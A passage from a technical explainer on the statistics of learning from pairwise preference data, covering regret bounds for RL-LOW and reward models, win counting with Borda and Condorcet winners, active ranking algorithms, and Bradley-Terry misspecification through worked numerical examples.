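In the three-action example with equal shares, $\gamma$ is 2 for every pair, but would be 3 if only direct comparisons were used. The second action has a hardness of 2/0.4² = 12.5 and the third has a hardness of 2/1² = 2, so $H=12.5$. If only 10% of the comparisons were between the first and second actions, with the rest split equally between the other pairs, $\gamma$ for these two would rise to 3.1 and $H$ to 19. The increase is modest because indirect comparisons through the third action make up for much of the missing data.

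Shared features can also amplify noise. In the example with accuracy and brevity, A's lead over C was the A–B difference minus twice the C–D difference. Doubling a difference multiplies its variance by four, so $\gamma$ is 2 + 8 = 10 when the comparisons are split equally between the two pairs. A leads C by 0.2, which gives $H=250$. Someone who knew this in advance could lower $H$ to 225 by using two thirds of the comparisons on C and D.

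The idea has a precedent in research on multi-armed bandits, where a learner chooses which option to measure next and observes its reward directly, with noise. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a simple regret of order $\exp(-cn/(H\ln K))$ for a method that drops options one at a time from a set of $K$, where $H$ is the sum of $1/\Delta^2$ over the options that are not best. Chen and Tan's version replaces the sum with a maximum and adds $\gamma$, because their learner cannot choose which comparisons it gets.

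### Matching bounds on the regret

Chen and Tan prove that for every problem that meets the span condition, and for all sufficiently large $n$,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n]\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{C_{\text{up}}\,H}\right),$$

where $C_{\text{up}}$ depends only on the reward bound $L$. To choose a wrong action, RL-LOW must underestimate the best action's lead over it by at least the gap. Part of the estimation error is a systematic bias, which arises because log-odds are a curved function of the win rate and because of the clipping. This bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, so it eventually drops below half the gap. After that, a mistake requires random noise larger than the other half. The noise has a variance of order $\gamma/n$ and thin tails, so the probability of this falls exponentially in $n\Delta^2/\gamma$. The action with the largest $\gamma/\Delta^2$ has the slowest decline, which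 is how $H$ enters the bound.

They also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Their proof changes the weights $\theta$ so that the hardest rival beats the best action by the same gap, using the change that alters the labels' distribution least. This alteration is proportional to $1/H$ per comparison. When $n/H$ is small, the original and changed problems produce nearly the same data, so any algorithm will often choose wrongly in at least one of them. The expected regret, summed over the two problems, is at least $\exp(-n/(C_{\text{lo}}H))$ for large $n$. The theorem covers problems whose hardest action is at least four times as hard as any other. The three-action example qualifies because its hardest action has hardness 12.5 and the next hardest has 2.

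The two bounds match in that $n/H$ appears in both exponents, but their constants are far apart. For $L=1$, the formulas in the proofs give $C_{\text{up}}$ as about nine million and $C_{\text{lo}}$ as about 0.27.

Like RL-LOW, fitting an ordinary linear reward model by maximum likelihood and taking its top action has exponentially falling regret for a fixed problem with fixed shares and fixed features. The error bound that Zhu and colleagues proved for maximum likelihood holds at every confidence level $1-\delta$, and the ordinary estimate does not depend on $\delta$. Solving the bound for the $\delta$ at which the error reaches the gap therefore gives a failure probability of roughly $\exp(d-cn/H)$, with the same $H$ and a constant $c$ that depends on the reward bound. Chen and Tan explain that this argument does not carry over to pessimistic maximum likelihood, because that method needs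 $\delta$ as an input and the right value depends on the unknown $H$.

Chen and Tan extend their result to problems in which actions change the state in a way the learner knows. Text generation is an example, since adding the word "Paris" to "The capital of France is" leads to a known next state. For these problems, they define hardness by comparing whole policies instead of single actions, and the bound is still exponential.

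### Two actions: choices improve faster than scores

With one state and two actions, RL-LOW picks the action that won more comparisons. The better action wins each comparison with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, so a mistake requires its win rate to fall from an expected $\sigma(\Delta)$ to one half or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

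$$P(\text{wrong choice})\le\exp\!\big(-2n\,(\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12)^2\big)\approx\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{8}\right).$$

The approximation holds for small gaps. Here $H=1/\Delta^2$, so this is the general bound with a constant of about 8 instead of nine million.

For a gap of 0.4, $\sigma(\Delta)-\frac12$ is 0.0987, and the bound falls to 1% at about 240 comparisons. For a gap of 0.04, it takes about 23,000. Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat loose, and calculating the error directly from the binomial distribution gives about 140 and 13,500 comparisons. Either way, a gap one tenth the size requires about 100 times as much data. Lowering the bound from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of comparisons.

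The estimated reward difference improves far more slowly than the choice:

| Comparisons, at a gap of 0.4 | Typical error of the estimated difference | Chance of choosing the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 2.3% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.003% |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | less than one in $10^{15}$ |

Four times as much data halves the typical error in the estimated difference. The choice is wrong only if the error exceeds 0.4 in the wrong direction. That threshold is twice the typical error with 100 comparisons and eight times the typical error with 1,600, so with 1,600 comparisons the choice is almost never wrong.

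*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the compared responses are drawn from a fixed policy, no estimator's worst-case error in the score parameters can fall faster than the slow rate of $1/\sqrt n$. The lower bound also contains a coverage factor, which can grow exponentially with the distance between that policy and the target.

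Regret itself falls only like $1/\sqrt n$ if the problem can get harder as the amount of data grows. In the two-action case, the bound on expected regret is about $\Delta\exp(-n\Delta^2/8)$. This is small when the gap is large, because mistakes are rare, and also when the gap is tiny, because each mistake adds little regret. The bound is largest at $\Delta=2/\sqrt n$, where it is about $1.2/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 comparisons, the worst gap is 0.02 and the expected regret is at most about 0.012. Chen and Tan prove a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ for RL-LOW on any problem that meets the span condition, at every sample size. This guarantee is more useful to someone who has a dataset but doesn't know the gaps.

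The exponential rate also depends on the fixed shares. Similarly, *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that a bandit learner must try each option a number of times proportional to $n$ for its simple regret to fall as fast as possible. A learner that tries to minimize its losses during learning tests bad options only about $\log n$ times, so its simple regret falls only polynomially.

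### The simulation and the private version

Chen and Tan tested RL-LOW on one artificial problem with two states, ten actions per state and five features. All five weights were 1. For each action, they drew random features that added up to 1, then lowered them slightly, by more for each later action, so that the first action was best in both states. They give the gap of the $i$-th action as $0.05i$, but by their construction it is $0.05(i-1)$, so the gaps of the other nine actions range from 0.05 to 0.45. They divided the data equally among all pairs and averaged the regret over 200 runs.

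RL-LOW did worse than pessimistic maximum likelihood on small datasets and better above about 150 comparisons. The problem has 90 pairs and the simulation rounds each pair's count up, so each pair has only two comparisons at that point. The result supports the theory but is weak evidence that RL-LOW is better in general, because pessimism helps when some actions have much less data than others, and here the data were spread evenly. Chen and Tan also did not run plain maximum likelihood, which would have shown whether the advantage comes from RL-LOW's weights or just from not being pessimistic.

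Preference labels can be sensitive, for example if they reveal political views, so Chen and Tan also made a version of the algorithm that protects them. It satisfies differential privacy, so changing any one label has only a limited effect on the probabilities of the possible outputs. This version adds random noise to each win rate before clipping it. The noise's standard deviation is proportional to $1/n$, while the sampling error is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so with enough data the noise becomes negligible and $H$ stays the same. At the privacy level of their main simulation, the noise is larger than the sampling error when a pair has ten comparisons (0.21 against 0.15) but less than half as large when it has 100 (0.02 against 0.05). Stronger privacy requires more data, sometimes substantially more in their simulations.

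### From the theorem to a real dataset

A user can't use the exponential bound to decide when to stop collecting comparisons, because $H$ depends on the gaps, which depend on the unknown rewards. The user could estimate $H$ from the fitted scores, but those scores are least reliable for actions nearly as good as the best, which matter most.

The "sufficiently large $n$" in the theorem can also be very large. The proof requires the bias to be below half the smallest gap. In the three-action example with $L=1$, the proof's bound on the bias gets that small only at about 29 billion comparisons, whereas a normal approximation suggests that RL-LOW reaches a 1% error rate at about 300 comparisons. The theorem describes how regret falls in the long run, but its constants are far too loose for planning how much data to collect.

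These constants also grow quickly with the reward bound. Raising $L$ from 1 to 2 multiplies $C_{\text{up}}$ by about 1,900. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because comparisons that one action almost always wins carry little information. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes exponential growth with the largest reward for maximum likelihood too.

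A learner that chooses its own comparisons can avoid part of the difficulty by stopping when the evidence is strong enough. *Optimal Top-$k$ Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) analyzes such an algorithm for finding the $k$ best options. When the permitted error probability $\delta$ is small, the algorithm uses on average about $\log(1/\delta)$ comparisons times a constant that depends on the problem. Unlike the size of a fixed dataset, this number adjusts to the problem's difficulty as the data come in, so nobody has to work it out beforehand.

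The theorem also requires a single best action in each state. If two actions tie for best, the gap is zero and $H$ is infinite, even though either choice is optimal. Near-ties make $H$ very large. An action with a gap of 0.001 contributes $\gamma$ times a million to $H$, even though it is only 0.001 worse than the best action. Language models can word the same answer in many ways, so near-ties are probably very common. When they occur, the $1/\sqrt n$ bound is more informative than the exponential one.

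RL-LOW also has a problem with language-model data, where most pairs appear only once. The win rate of such a pair is 0 or 1, so its clipped log-odds are $-2L$ or $2L$, whatever the true difference. Averaging over many pairs with the same feature difference does not fix this. If their reward difference is $D$, the average approaches $2L(2\sigma(D)-1)$ instead of $D$. In the example with accuracy and brevity, suppose that response A is better than response B by 2 and response C is better than response D by 0.9, so A is better than C by 2 − 2(0.9) = 0.2. If every prompt supplies one comparison with one of these two feature differences, RL-LOW's estimate of A's lead over C approaches $-0.16L$, so it chooses C even when there are many prompts. This does not contradict the theorem, because each pair's share of the data shrinks as prompts are added. Maximum likelihood uses each label directly and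 does not have this bias.

Finally, the features must stay fixed. But developers usually adjust the whole network when they train a reward model, so the features change along with the weights.

### Rates for neural-network rewards

Results for neural networks need weaker assumptions than linearity, but the error falls more slowly. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume only that the reward is a function of a $d$-dimensional input with smoothness $\beta$. They fit a deep network by maximum likelihood and choose the highest-scoring action.

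The role of the gap passes to a margin condition, which limits how many states have a close contest. For each rival, the share of states in which the best action's win probability exceeds one half by no more than $t$ must be at most a constant times $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, halving $t$ halves the permitted share. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, close contests disappear, and $\alpha=0$ means no restriction at all. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is then at most of order

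$$n^{-\frac{\beta}{(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)}} .$$

With ten inputs and $\beta=2$, halving this bound requires 128 times as much data when $\alpha$ is close to 1, about 16,000 times as much at $\alpha=0.5$, and about two million times as much with no margin. At a $1/\sqrt n$ rate, halving the bound would require only four times as much. With 1,000 inputs, it requires more than $10^{150}$ times as much data even when $\alpha$ is close to 1. Smoothness alone therefore cannot explain why reward models work on language, where the inputs are high-dimensional. The models' features must already contain much of the relevant structure.

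The rate stays polynomial even when there are no close contests, because the proof uses only the average squared error of the scores. If every gap is at least $k$, choosing wrongly in a state requires a score error of about $k$ there. The share of states with a wrong choice is therefore at most the average squared error divided by something like $k^2$, and this bound falls no faster than the squared error. Pukdee and colleagues use the same step for general classes of reward models to show that the share of pairs ordered correctly is at least the share with a true reward difference above $k$, minus an error term proportional to $1/k^2$. The error term shrinks with more data and grows when the comparisons connect the actions poorly. Both results are upper bounds on error, so they leave open whether regret can fall faster.

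Luo and colleagues' guarantee also requires good coverage. It assumes a finite set of actions that people compare often enough for the comparison graph to be well connected, and the bound worsens as the number of actions grows. The guarantee therefore suits a recommender system with a fixed catalog better than a language model that writes new responses to every prompt.

Luo and colleagues ran experiments with ten-dimensional states, two actions and a wave-shaped true reward. They trained networks of many sizes on 16,384 comparisons each. Regret first fell as the networks grew and then rose again, with a broad range of sizes close to the best. They also replaced the win probabilities of 10% to 80% of the training pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, and regret increased with the share they replaced. They take this as support for filtering out ambiguous pairs. But the experiment made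 pairs look ambiguous by replacing their true probabilities with misleading ones, which is different from including pairs that are truly close. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a close comparison gives more information about the reward difference than a lopsided one, so discarding it could do harm.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) also proves a convergence rate for Bradley-Terry reward models built on deep networks. The analysis is meant for language-model data, where comparisons are sparse.

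Other researchers have studied whether the network's parameters approach the true ones. Zhu and colleagues extended their linear bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a positive term that does not depend on $n$. This term reflects how strongly the reward function curves as its parameters change. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that such a bound cannot show whether the error goes to zero. They remove the constant term to get a bound that falls like $1/\sqrt n$, and they derive a similar bound on the resulting policy's loss.

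Chen and colleagues' result requires the true reward to belong to the class of functions that the network can represent, and the search to stay within a sufficiently small region of parameter space. The data must also be informative about every parameter. Specifically, the gradients of the compared reward differences with respect to the parameters must span all directions. With $n$ comparisons they span at most $n$ directions, so a reward model with a billion parameters needs at least a billion comparisons. Even that many may not be enough, because in many networks doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every score unchanged. No comparison can then distinguish the two settings, so the parameters have no unique true value, although the scores may still be accurate.

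Chen and colleagues' experiment was small enough to avoid the first of these problems. They trained a reward model with 84 parameters for a simulated running robot, starting from 100 comparisons, and it predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen trajectories raised accuracy to 77%. When they instead chose the 50 to fill in the least-covered parameter directions, accuracy rose to 96%. Choosing informative data evidently helped far more than adding random data, at least in a model of this size. In both cases the theory assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether any meaningful error bound holds when no setting does.

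## Finding the best option by counting wins, without a reward model

The guarantees so far assume that a reward lies behind people's choices and that the method can represent it. For a short, fixed list of options, such as ten candidate logos, a method can drop both assumptions and count wins:

1. Compare each option many times with opponents drawn at random from the rest of the list.
2. Divide the option's wins by its number of comparisons.
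3. Return the option with the highest win rate.

If there are $K$ options and option $i$ beats option $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, then the win rate of option $i$ approaches

$$\tau_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}$$

as the comparisons accumulate. This average is the option's Borda score, and the option with the highest score is the Borda winner. For the three actions with rewards 1.0, 0.6 and 0, the Borda scores are 0.665, 0.523 and 0.312, so the Borda winner is also the action with the highest reward. But the definition does not mention rewards, and every table of win probabilities has a Borda winner, apart from ties.

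Suppose the Borda winner's true win rate exceeds the runner-up's by $g$, and each option gets $T$ comparisons of its own. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given rival has a higher observed win rate than the Borda winner is at most $e^{-Tg^2}$. With $K-1$ rivals, $T$ must be of order $\log K/g^2$ to make a mistake unlikely, for a total of order $K\log K/g^2$. For ten options, a lead of 0.05 and a 1% chance of error, this comes to about 2,700 comparisons per option, or 27,000 in all. The probability that win counting picks the wrong option approaches zero as $T$ grows.

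*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2018) proved that win counting is optimal up to a constant factor, with no condition on the win probabilities. When the pairs are drawn at random in advance, every method needs at least order $K\log K/g^2$ comparisons on the hardest problems with a given lead $g$. The result also covers finding the top $k$ options and ranking the whole list. Counting is several orders of magnitude faster to compute than the alternatives.

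### What the Bradley-Terry assumption adds

If people compare every pair equally often, fitting a Bradley-Terry model ranks the options in the same order as counting wins, even if the model is wrong. Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. With equally frequent comparisons, a higher score means more expected wins, and therefore more actual wins. In the three-action example, a normal approximation suggests that win counting reaches a 1% error rate at about 280 comparisons, much the same as RL-LOW.

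The Bradley-Terry assumption helps when the comparisons are unbalanced. Suppose 10% of the records compare the first action with the second, and 90% compare the second with the third. The first action wins 59.9% of its comparisons, all against the second. The second wins 62.1% of its comparisons, mostly against the third, which is weaker. Counting wins therefore picks the second action, however large the dataset. A Bradley-Terry fit accounts for the opponents' strength and picks the first.

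Another remedy, which needs no model, is to compute a separate win rate against each opponent and average these rates with equal weights. But it requires data on every pair, whereas the Bradley-Terry model needs only enough pairs to connect all the options.

Weak stochastic transitivity is a much milder assumption than the Bradley-Terry model. It requires only that some ranking exists in which the higher option of any pair wins more than half the time. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C, so a method can infer this without comparing A and C directly. But if A and B both usually beat C, a method can't infer which of A and B usually wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it could do so from how often each beats C. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) introduces a ranking method that relies only on the weak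 assumption and still works when many pairs are missing.

### Borda winners and Condorcet winners

A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each other option taken singly. In the following example, it is not the Borda winner:

| Option | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.550 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.90 | 0.675 |
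| C | 0.45 | 0.10 | – | 0.275 |

A beats both of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner. B has the highest Borda score because it beats C easily. Removing C makes A the Borda winner as well, so the Borda winner can depend on an option that loses to all the others. A Condorcet winner remains the winner when other options are removed, but it may not exist, because no option beats all the others in a cycle such as rock-paper-scissors.

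Under the Bradley-Terry model, both winners are the option with the highest score. They are also the same option under strong stochastic transitivity, which requires a higher-ranked option to beat any weaker opponent at least as often as a lower-ranked option does. The example violates this condition because A ranks above B but beats C less often than B does.

Without a reward, the user has to decide whether the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner counts as best. The Borda winner is the natural choice if the option will be compared with a typical alternative from the list. The Condorcet winner suits cases where the option must win a majority vote against each alternative individually.

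The two can also require different amounts of data. In the example, if every pair is compared equally often, counting wins identifies B with 99% confidence after about 115 comparisons per pair. Confirming that A beats both rivals takes about 660 per pair, because A's margins are so small.

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, asked which ranking methods converge to the best ranking, meaning the one that disagrees with as few comparisons as possible. They considered comparisons drawn at random and found that different methods need different conditions:

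- Rank centrality, which scores options by a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners, converges if the Bradley-Terry model holds. So does a least-squares method.
- Averaging the win rates against each opponent, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood, both converge under a weaker "low-noise" condition. It requires that whenever one option usually beats another, it also has the higher Borda score.
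- A method based on support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, converges under a still weaker condition, which allows some opponents to count for more than others.

The example with A, B and C fails the low-noise condition because A usually beats B but has a lower Borda score. The best ranking is A, B, C. With equal data on every pair, both win counting and a Bradley-Terry fit converge to B, A, C. Giving less weight to results against C would put A first.

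A follow-up, *Ranking from Stochastic Pairwise Preferences* (Rajkumar, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2015), allows preferences with cycles. It shows that existing methods can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, and it gives new methods that rank it first with enough data. It describes the 2014 results as covering preferences without cycles, which slightly overstates what win counting can do, because win counting picks the wrong option in the example even though the example has no cycle.

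### Choosing the next comparison

A learner that picks its own comparisons can stop testing options that are clearly bad. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don’t Help*, turned win counting into such a method. To find the single best option, their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Compare every option still in contention with an opponent drawn at random from the whole list, and update its win rate.
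2. Calculate a margin of error, which shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds.
3. Drop every option whose win rate is more than four margins below the leader's.
4. Stop when the leader is more than four margins ahead of every remaining rival.

The opponents include options the algorithm has dropped, because the Borda score is an average over the full list. With a suitable margin, the algorithm returns the Borda winner with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the user chooses the error tolerance $\delta$.

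An option that trails the winner by $\Delta_i$ in Borda score drops out after about $1/\Delta_i^2$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total number of comparisons is therefore about the sum of $1/\Delta_i^2$ over the losing options, plus $1/g^2$ for the winner. A method that spreads its comparisons evenly needs about $1/g^2$ for every option. For ten options with Borda scores 0.05 apart, that is about four times as many comparisons as when losing options are dropped along the way. For 100 options spaced 0.005 apart, it is about 38 times as many.

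Heckel and colleagues then proved that knowing the win probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of comparisons an algorithm needs by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as those probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. The reduction is small even though the model has few parameters, because the logistic function is almost a straight line near one half, so adding up log-odds is nearly the same as averaging win rates.

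The lower bound depends heavily on this condition. Its constant is 0.16 when every win probability lies between 37.5% and 62.5%. By the theorem's formula, the constant is about 180 times smaller if probabilities can range from 5% to 95%, so the bound does not rule out an algorithm that needs far fewer comparisons. In the extreme case where the better option always wins, an algorithm that knows this can sort the list with on the order of $K\log K$ comparisons. Win counting needs on the order of $K^2\log K$, a thousand times as many for 1,000 options, because the best two options both beat nearly everything and their win rates differ by only 0.001.

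Simulations with ten options fit this pattern. Heckel and colleagues' algorithm needed fewer comparisons than two others that rely on stronger assumptions, except when some win probabilities were very close to one. The researchers then replaced a growing share of the Bradley-Terry probabilities with random numbers. Their algorithm still found the Borda winner, while the other two failed more often as the share grew. Random numbers are a severe test, and real preferences may depart less from the model. Heckel and colleagues also point out that the other two algorithms were not designed for this test.

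### Shrinking the error tolerance instead of growing the dataset

Goldberger and Rudi improve on the logarithmic factor in *Optimal Top-$k$ Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, but they assume that scores determine the win probabilities, as in the Bradley-Terry model. After each comparison, their algorithm refits the scores by maximum likelihood. When the goal is the single best option, it then checks how well the data rule out each rival to the leader, and shifts comparisons toward the pairs most informative about the rivals hardest to exclude. Those pairs need not include the leader. The algorithm stops when the evidence against every rival passes a threshold.

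They call the algorithm "asymptotically optimal". In this field, the phrase usually refers to an error tolerance going to zero on a fixed problem. If $N_\delta$ is the number of comparisons before the algorithm stops, their theorem concerns

$$\lim_{\delta\to 0}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_\delta]}{\log(1/\delta)},$$

and proves that this limit is as small as any algorithm can make it, including the constant. In the consistency results of Chen and Tan, somebody else fixes the pairs, the dataset grows, and the error falls as a result. Here the user sets the error, and the algorithm decides how much data to collect.

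The two kinds of limit are related because a smaller tolerance requires more comparisons. As the tolerance $\delta$ approaches zero, any part of the comparison count that does not grow with $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes negligible. But this logarithm grows slowly, from 4.6 at a tolerance of 1% to 13.8 at one in a million, so that part can still account for most of the comparisons at any tolerance a user would choose.

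Goldberger and Rudi saw this in simulations with lists of up to 100 options and a tolerance of 1%. When they drew scores at random between −5 and 5, their algorithm used fewer comparisons than that of Heckel and colleagues. Many win probabilities in this setup are close to 0 or 1, which is where a parametric model can help. When they instead spaced the scores 0.1 apart, so that longer lists had a wider range of scores, their algorithm needed more comparisons as the list grew, while SEEKS, an elimination method that does not fit scores, did not. Their algorithm's stopping threshold contains a term that grows with the size of the scores and becomes negligible only at very small tolerances. In some cases, even a version given the ideal shares of comparisons in advance did worse than existing methods.

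The same issue is more serious in the search for a Condorcet winner. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) assumes only that such a winner exists. A learner can identify it by showing either that it beats every other option or that every other option loses to at least one option.

The second route is sometimes far cheaper. Suppose that one of 100 options beats each of the others with probability 0.51, and that each of the other 99 loses to ten opponents with probability 0.9. Estimating a probability that differs from one half by $\Delta$ takes about $\log(1/\delta)/\Delta^2$ comparisons. At a tolerance of 1%, confirming all 99 narrow wins takes about 4.6 million. Confirming one heavy defeat for each losing option takes only about 2,800. The learner must also find an opponent that inflicts a heavy defeat, which adds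 about 6,500 comparisons because one opponent in ten will do. (These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

Saad and colleagues' algorithm uses whichever route needs fewer comparisons, without knowing the win probabilities in advance. They also prove lower bounds showing that the comparisons needed to find good opponents are unavoidable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the second route gives no advantage because the best option is every other option's strongest opponent.

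Karnin's 2016 algorithm looks nearly ideal as the tolerance goes to zero, but the bound on the number of comparisons it needs also has a term of at least order $K^2$. For 1,000 options, that term is at least a million comparisons, whatever the tolerance. In simulations, Saad and colleagues found that Karnin's method was competitive with theirs at 64 options, but the number of comparisons it needed rose much faster than theirs between 100 and 900 options. They scaled each method by a constant chosen beforehand, so the growth is more informative than the exact number of comparisons.

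Bounds on the average number of comparisons can also mislead anyone with a fixed budget. Saad and colleagues show that, for very small tolerances, an algorithm can need up to $K$ times as many comparisons to finish with probability $1-\delta$ as those bounds suggest.

### A new prompt has no wins to count

All these methods need the same options to be compared repeatedly. A language model gets new prompts and can write responses that nobody has compared, so there are no wins to count. Even in the InstructGPT data, each response appears in only three to eight comparisons, all from one person's ranking, so counting wins for a prompt returns that person's favorite. Collecting 27,000 comparisons for each of the 33,000 prompts would require about 890 million in total.

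Win counting still works for choosing among finished systems, such as the chatbots on a public leaderboard, because voters compare each one on many different prompts. The winner is the chatbot that does best on average over the prompts voters happen to type. Its win count can't be used to choose between two of its responses to a new prompt.

For a new prompt, a method has to generalize through shared features. A reward model does this, and so can a fitted preference function, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the chance that the first wins. The preference function does not require win probabilities to come from scores, so it can represent the example with A, B and C, and also cycles. To choose among several new responses, a method can estimate each one's Borda score by averaging its predicted chances of beating the others.

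Comparing every pair of 100 responses with a preference function takes 4,950 evaluations, while scoring them with a reward model takes 100. A preference function also loses the main advantage of counting, which is that recorded win rates are right in the long run whatever the preferences look like. Its win rates are predictions that are right only if the fitted function generalizes correctly, so coverage and misspecification remain problems even without a reward model.

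### Too many policies to count

Some problems fall between a short list and open-ended text: they have a limited number of states and actions but too many policies to test one by one. With 20 states and four actions in each, about a trillion policies pick one action per state. In *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) study how to find the best policy in such problems when people compare trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions).

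Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning, keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and another over how actions might change the state. It starts with a fixed set of comparisons and then chooses new ones. It is inspired by Top-Two Thompson Sampling, in which a learner draws two different candidates for the best option from its current beliefs and gathers evidence to determine which is better. Each comparison changes the beliefs about the reward, and therefore about all trillion policies, whereas counting wins would provide information only about the two policies that produced the trajectories.

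The algorithm proposed by Agnihotri and colleagues also depends on a reward, although they present learning from comparisons as more robust than RLHF, which depends on a learned reward model. Their algorithm accounts for uncertainty by tracking many possible reward functions instead of fitting just one, but it assumes one of them explains the choices.

The algorithm has a proven bound on its Bayesian simple regret, which is the regret averaged over problems drawn from its prior distribution. This is weaker than a guarantee for every problem, because a problem with very low prior probability hardly affects the average. In tests on simulated tasks and image generation, an approximation of the algorithm that needs less computation did better than existing methods.

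Agnihotri and colleagues allow the initial comparisons to come from a rater of limited "competence", and the data may also be biased or come from unsuitable trajectories. To update its beliefs, the algorithm still needs a rule for how likely a rater is to make each choice under each possible reward. A less competent rater makes noisier choices, but if the rule is correct, more comparisons can average out that noise. They cannot average out disagreement between raters who want different things if the rule treats that disagreement as error.

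## What is learned when no single reward explains the choices

Suppose 55% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Each person always chooses according to their own ranking. A then wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% with C, while B beats C every time. No Bradley-Terry scores can produce these win rates. Since A does equally well against B and C, the model would have to give B and C the same score, but then B would beat C only half the time.

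The model in this example fails because it gives each response one score while the two groups want different things, not because anyone is confused or careless. A developer can still fit the model and get scores and a top response.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood then approaches the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data. Let $p(a\succ b\mid s)$ be the true probability that $a$ wins a comparison with $b$ in state $s$, and let $w(s,a,b)$ be that pair's share of the records. With unlimited data, the fitted reward minimizes

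$$\sum_{s,\{a,b\}} w(s,a,b)\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(a\succ b\mid s)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(s,a)-r(s,b)\big)\Big),$$

$$\text{where}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Here the KL divergence measures how far the model's win probability is from the true one. If some set of scores reproduces every win probability, the minimum divergence is zero and the fit finds those scores. Otherwise some error remains, and more comparisons of the same kind remove the noise in the estimated win rates but not this error.

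When the Bradley-Terry model is false, the weights $w$ help determine what the estimates converge to, whereas under a true model they change only how fast the estimates improve.

The model can fit perfectly even if its scores don't measure quality. Pukdee and colleagues show that it fits exactly whenever the winning and losing responses are drawn independently from two separate sources. This happens, for example, when a developer labels a strong language model's responses as winners and a weak model's as losers, without anyone judging the pairs. A response's score is then the natural logarithm of how often the strong model writes it divided by how often the weak model does. A response that the strong model writes twice as often as the weak one scores 0.69 higher than a response both write equally often, even if readers would prefer the second.

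### A, B and C in full

To find the fitted scores in the opening example, give the pairs A–B and A–C a weight of 1 each and the pair B–C a weight of $w$. Since maximum likelihood matches expected wins to actual wins, the scores of A and B must satisfy

$$\sigma(r_A-r_B)+\sigma(r_A-r_C)=0.55+0.55,$$

$$\sigma(r_B-r_A)+w\,\sigma(r_B-r_C)=0.45+w.$$

The equation for C follows from these two. Solving them for different weights gives:

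| | True probability | Fit with $w=1$ | Fit with $w=1/8$ | Fit with $w=1/20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| A beats C | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| B beats C | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Top response | | B | A and B tie | A |

When people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward model ranks B first, in agreement with the average win rates of 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C. But A is the Condorcet winner, and a majority even ranks it first. The model gets the direction of the A–B comparison wrong because ranking B above A lets it fit B's perfect record against C more closely. Its average KL divergence is 0.112, compared with 0.128 for the best model that doesn't put B above A.

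The threshold of one eighth is the weight at which A and B have the same score. With equal scores, each beats the other half the time, so the first equation makes A's fitted chance of beating C equal to 0.6, and B's chance is the same. The second equation becomes $0.5+0.6w=0.45+w$, which gives $w=1/8$. A and B tie only at this weight, so their order can change only there. B leads at $w=1$, and A leads as $w$ approaches zero, where only the comparisons involving A count. A therefore comes first whenever people compare B with C less than one eighth as often as each of the other two pairs, which means in fewer than one record in 17.

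Someone who wants the majority's choice can therefore be worse off with a larger dataset. With ten comparisons per pair, A comes first by chance in about one dataset in six, but with 100 per pair, it does so in less than one in a thousand.

### Hidden context

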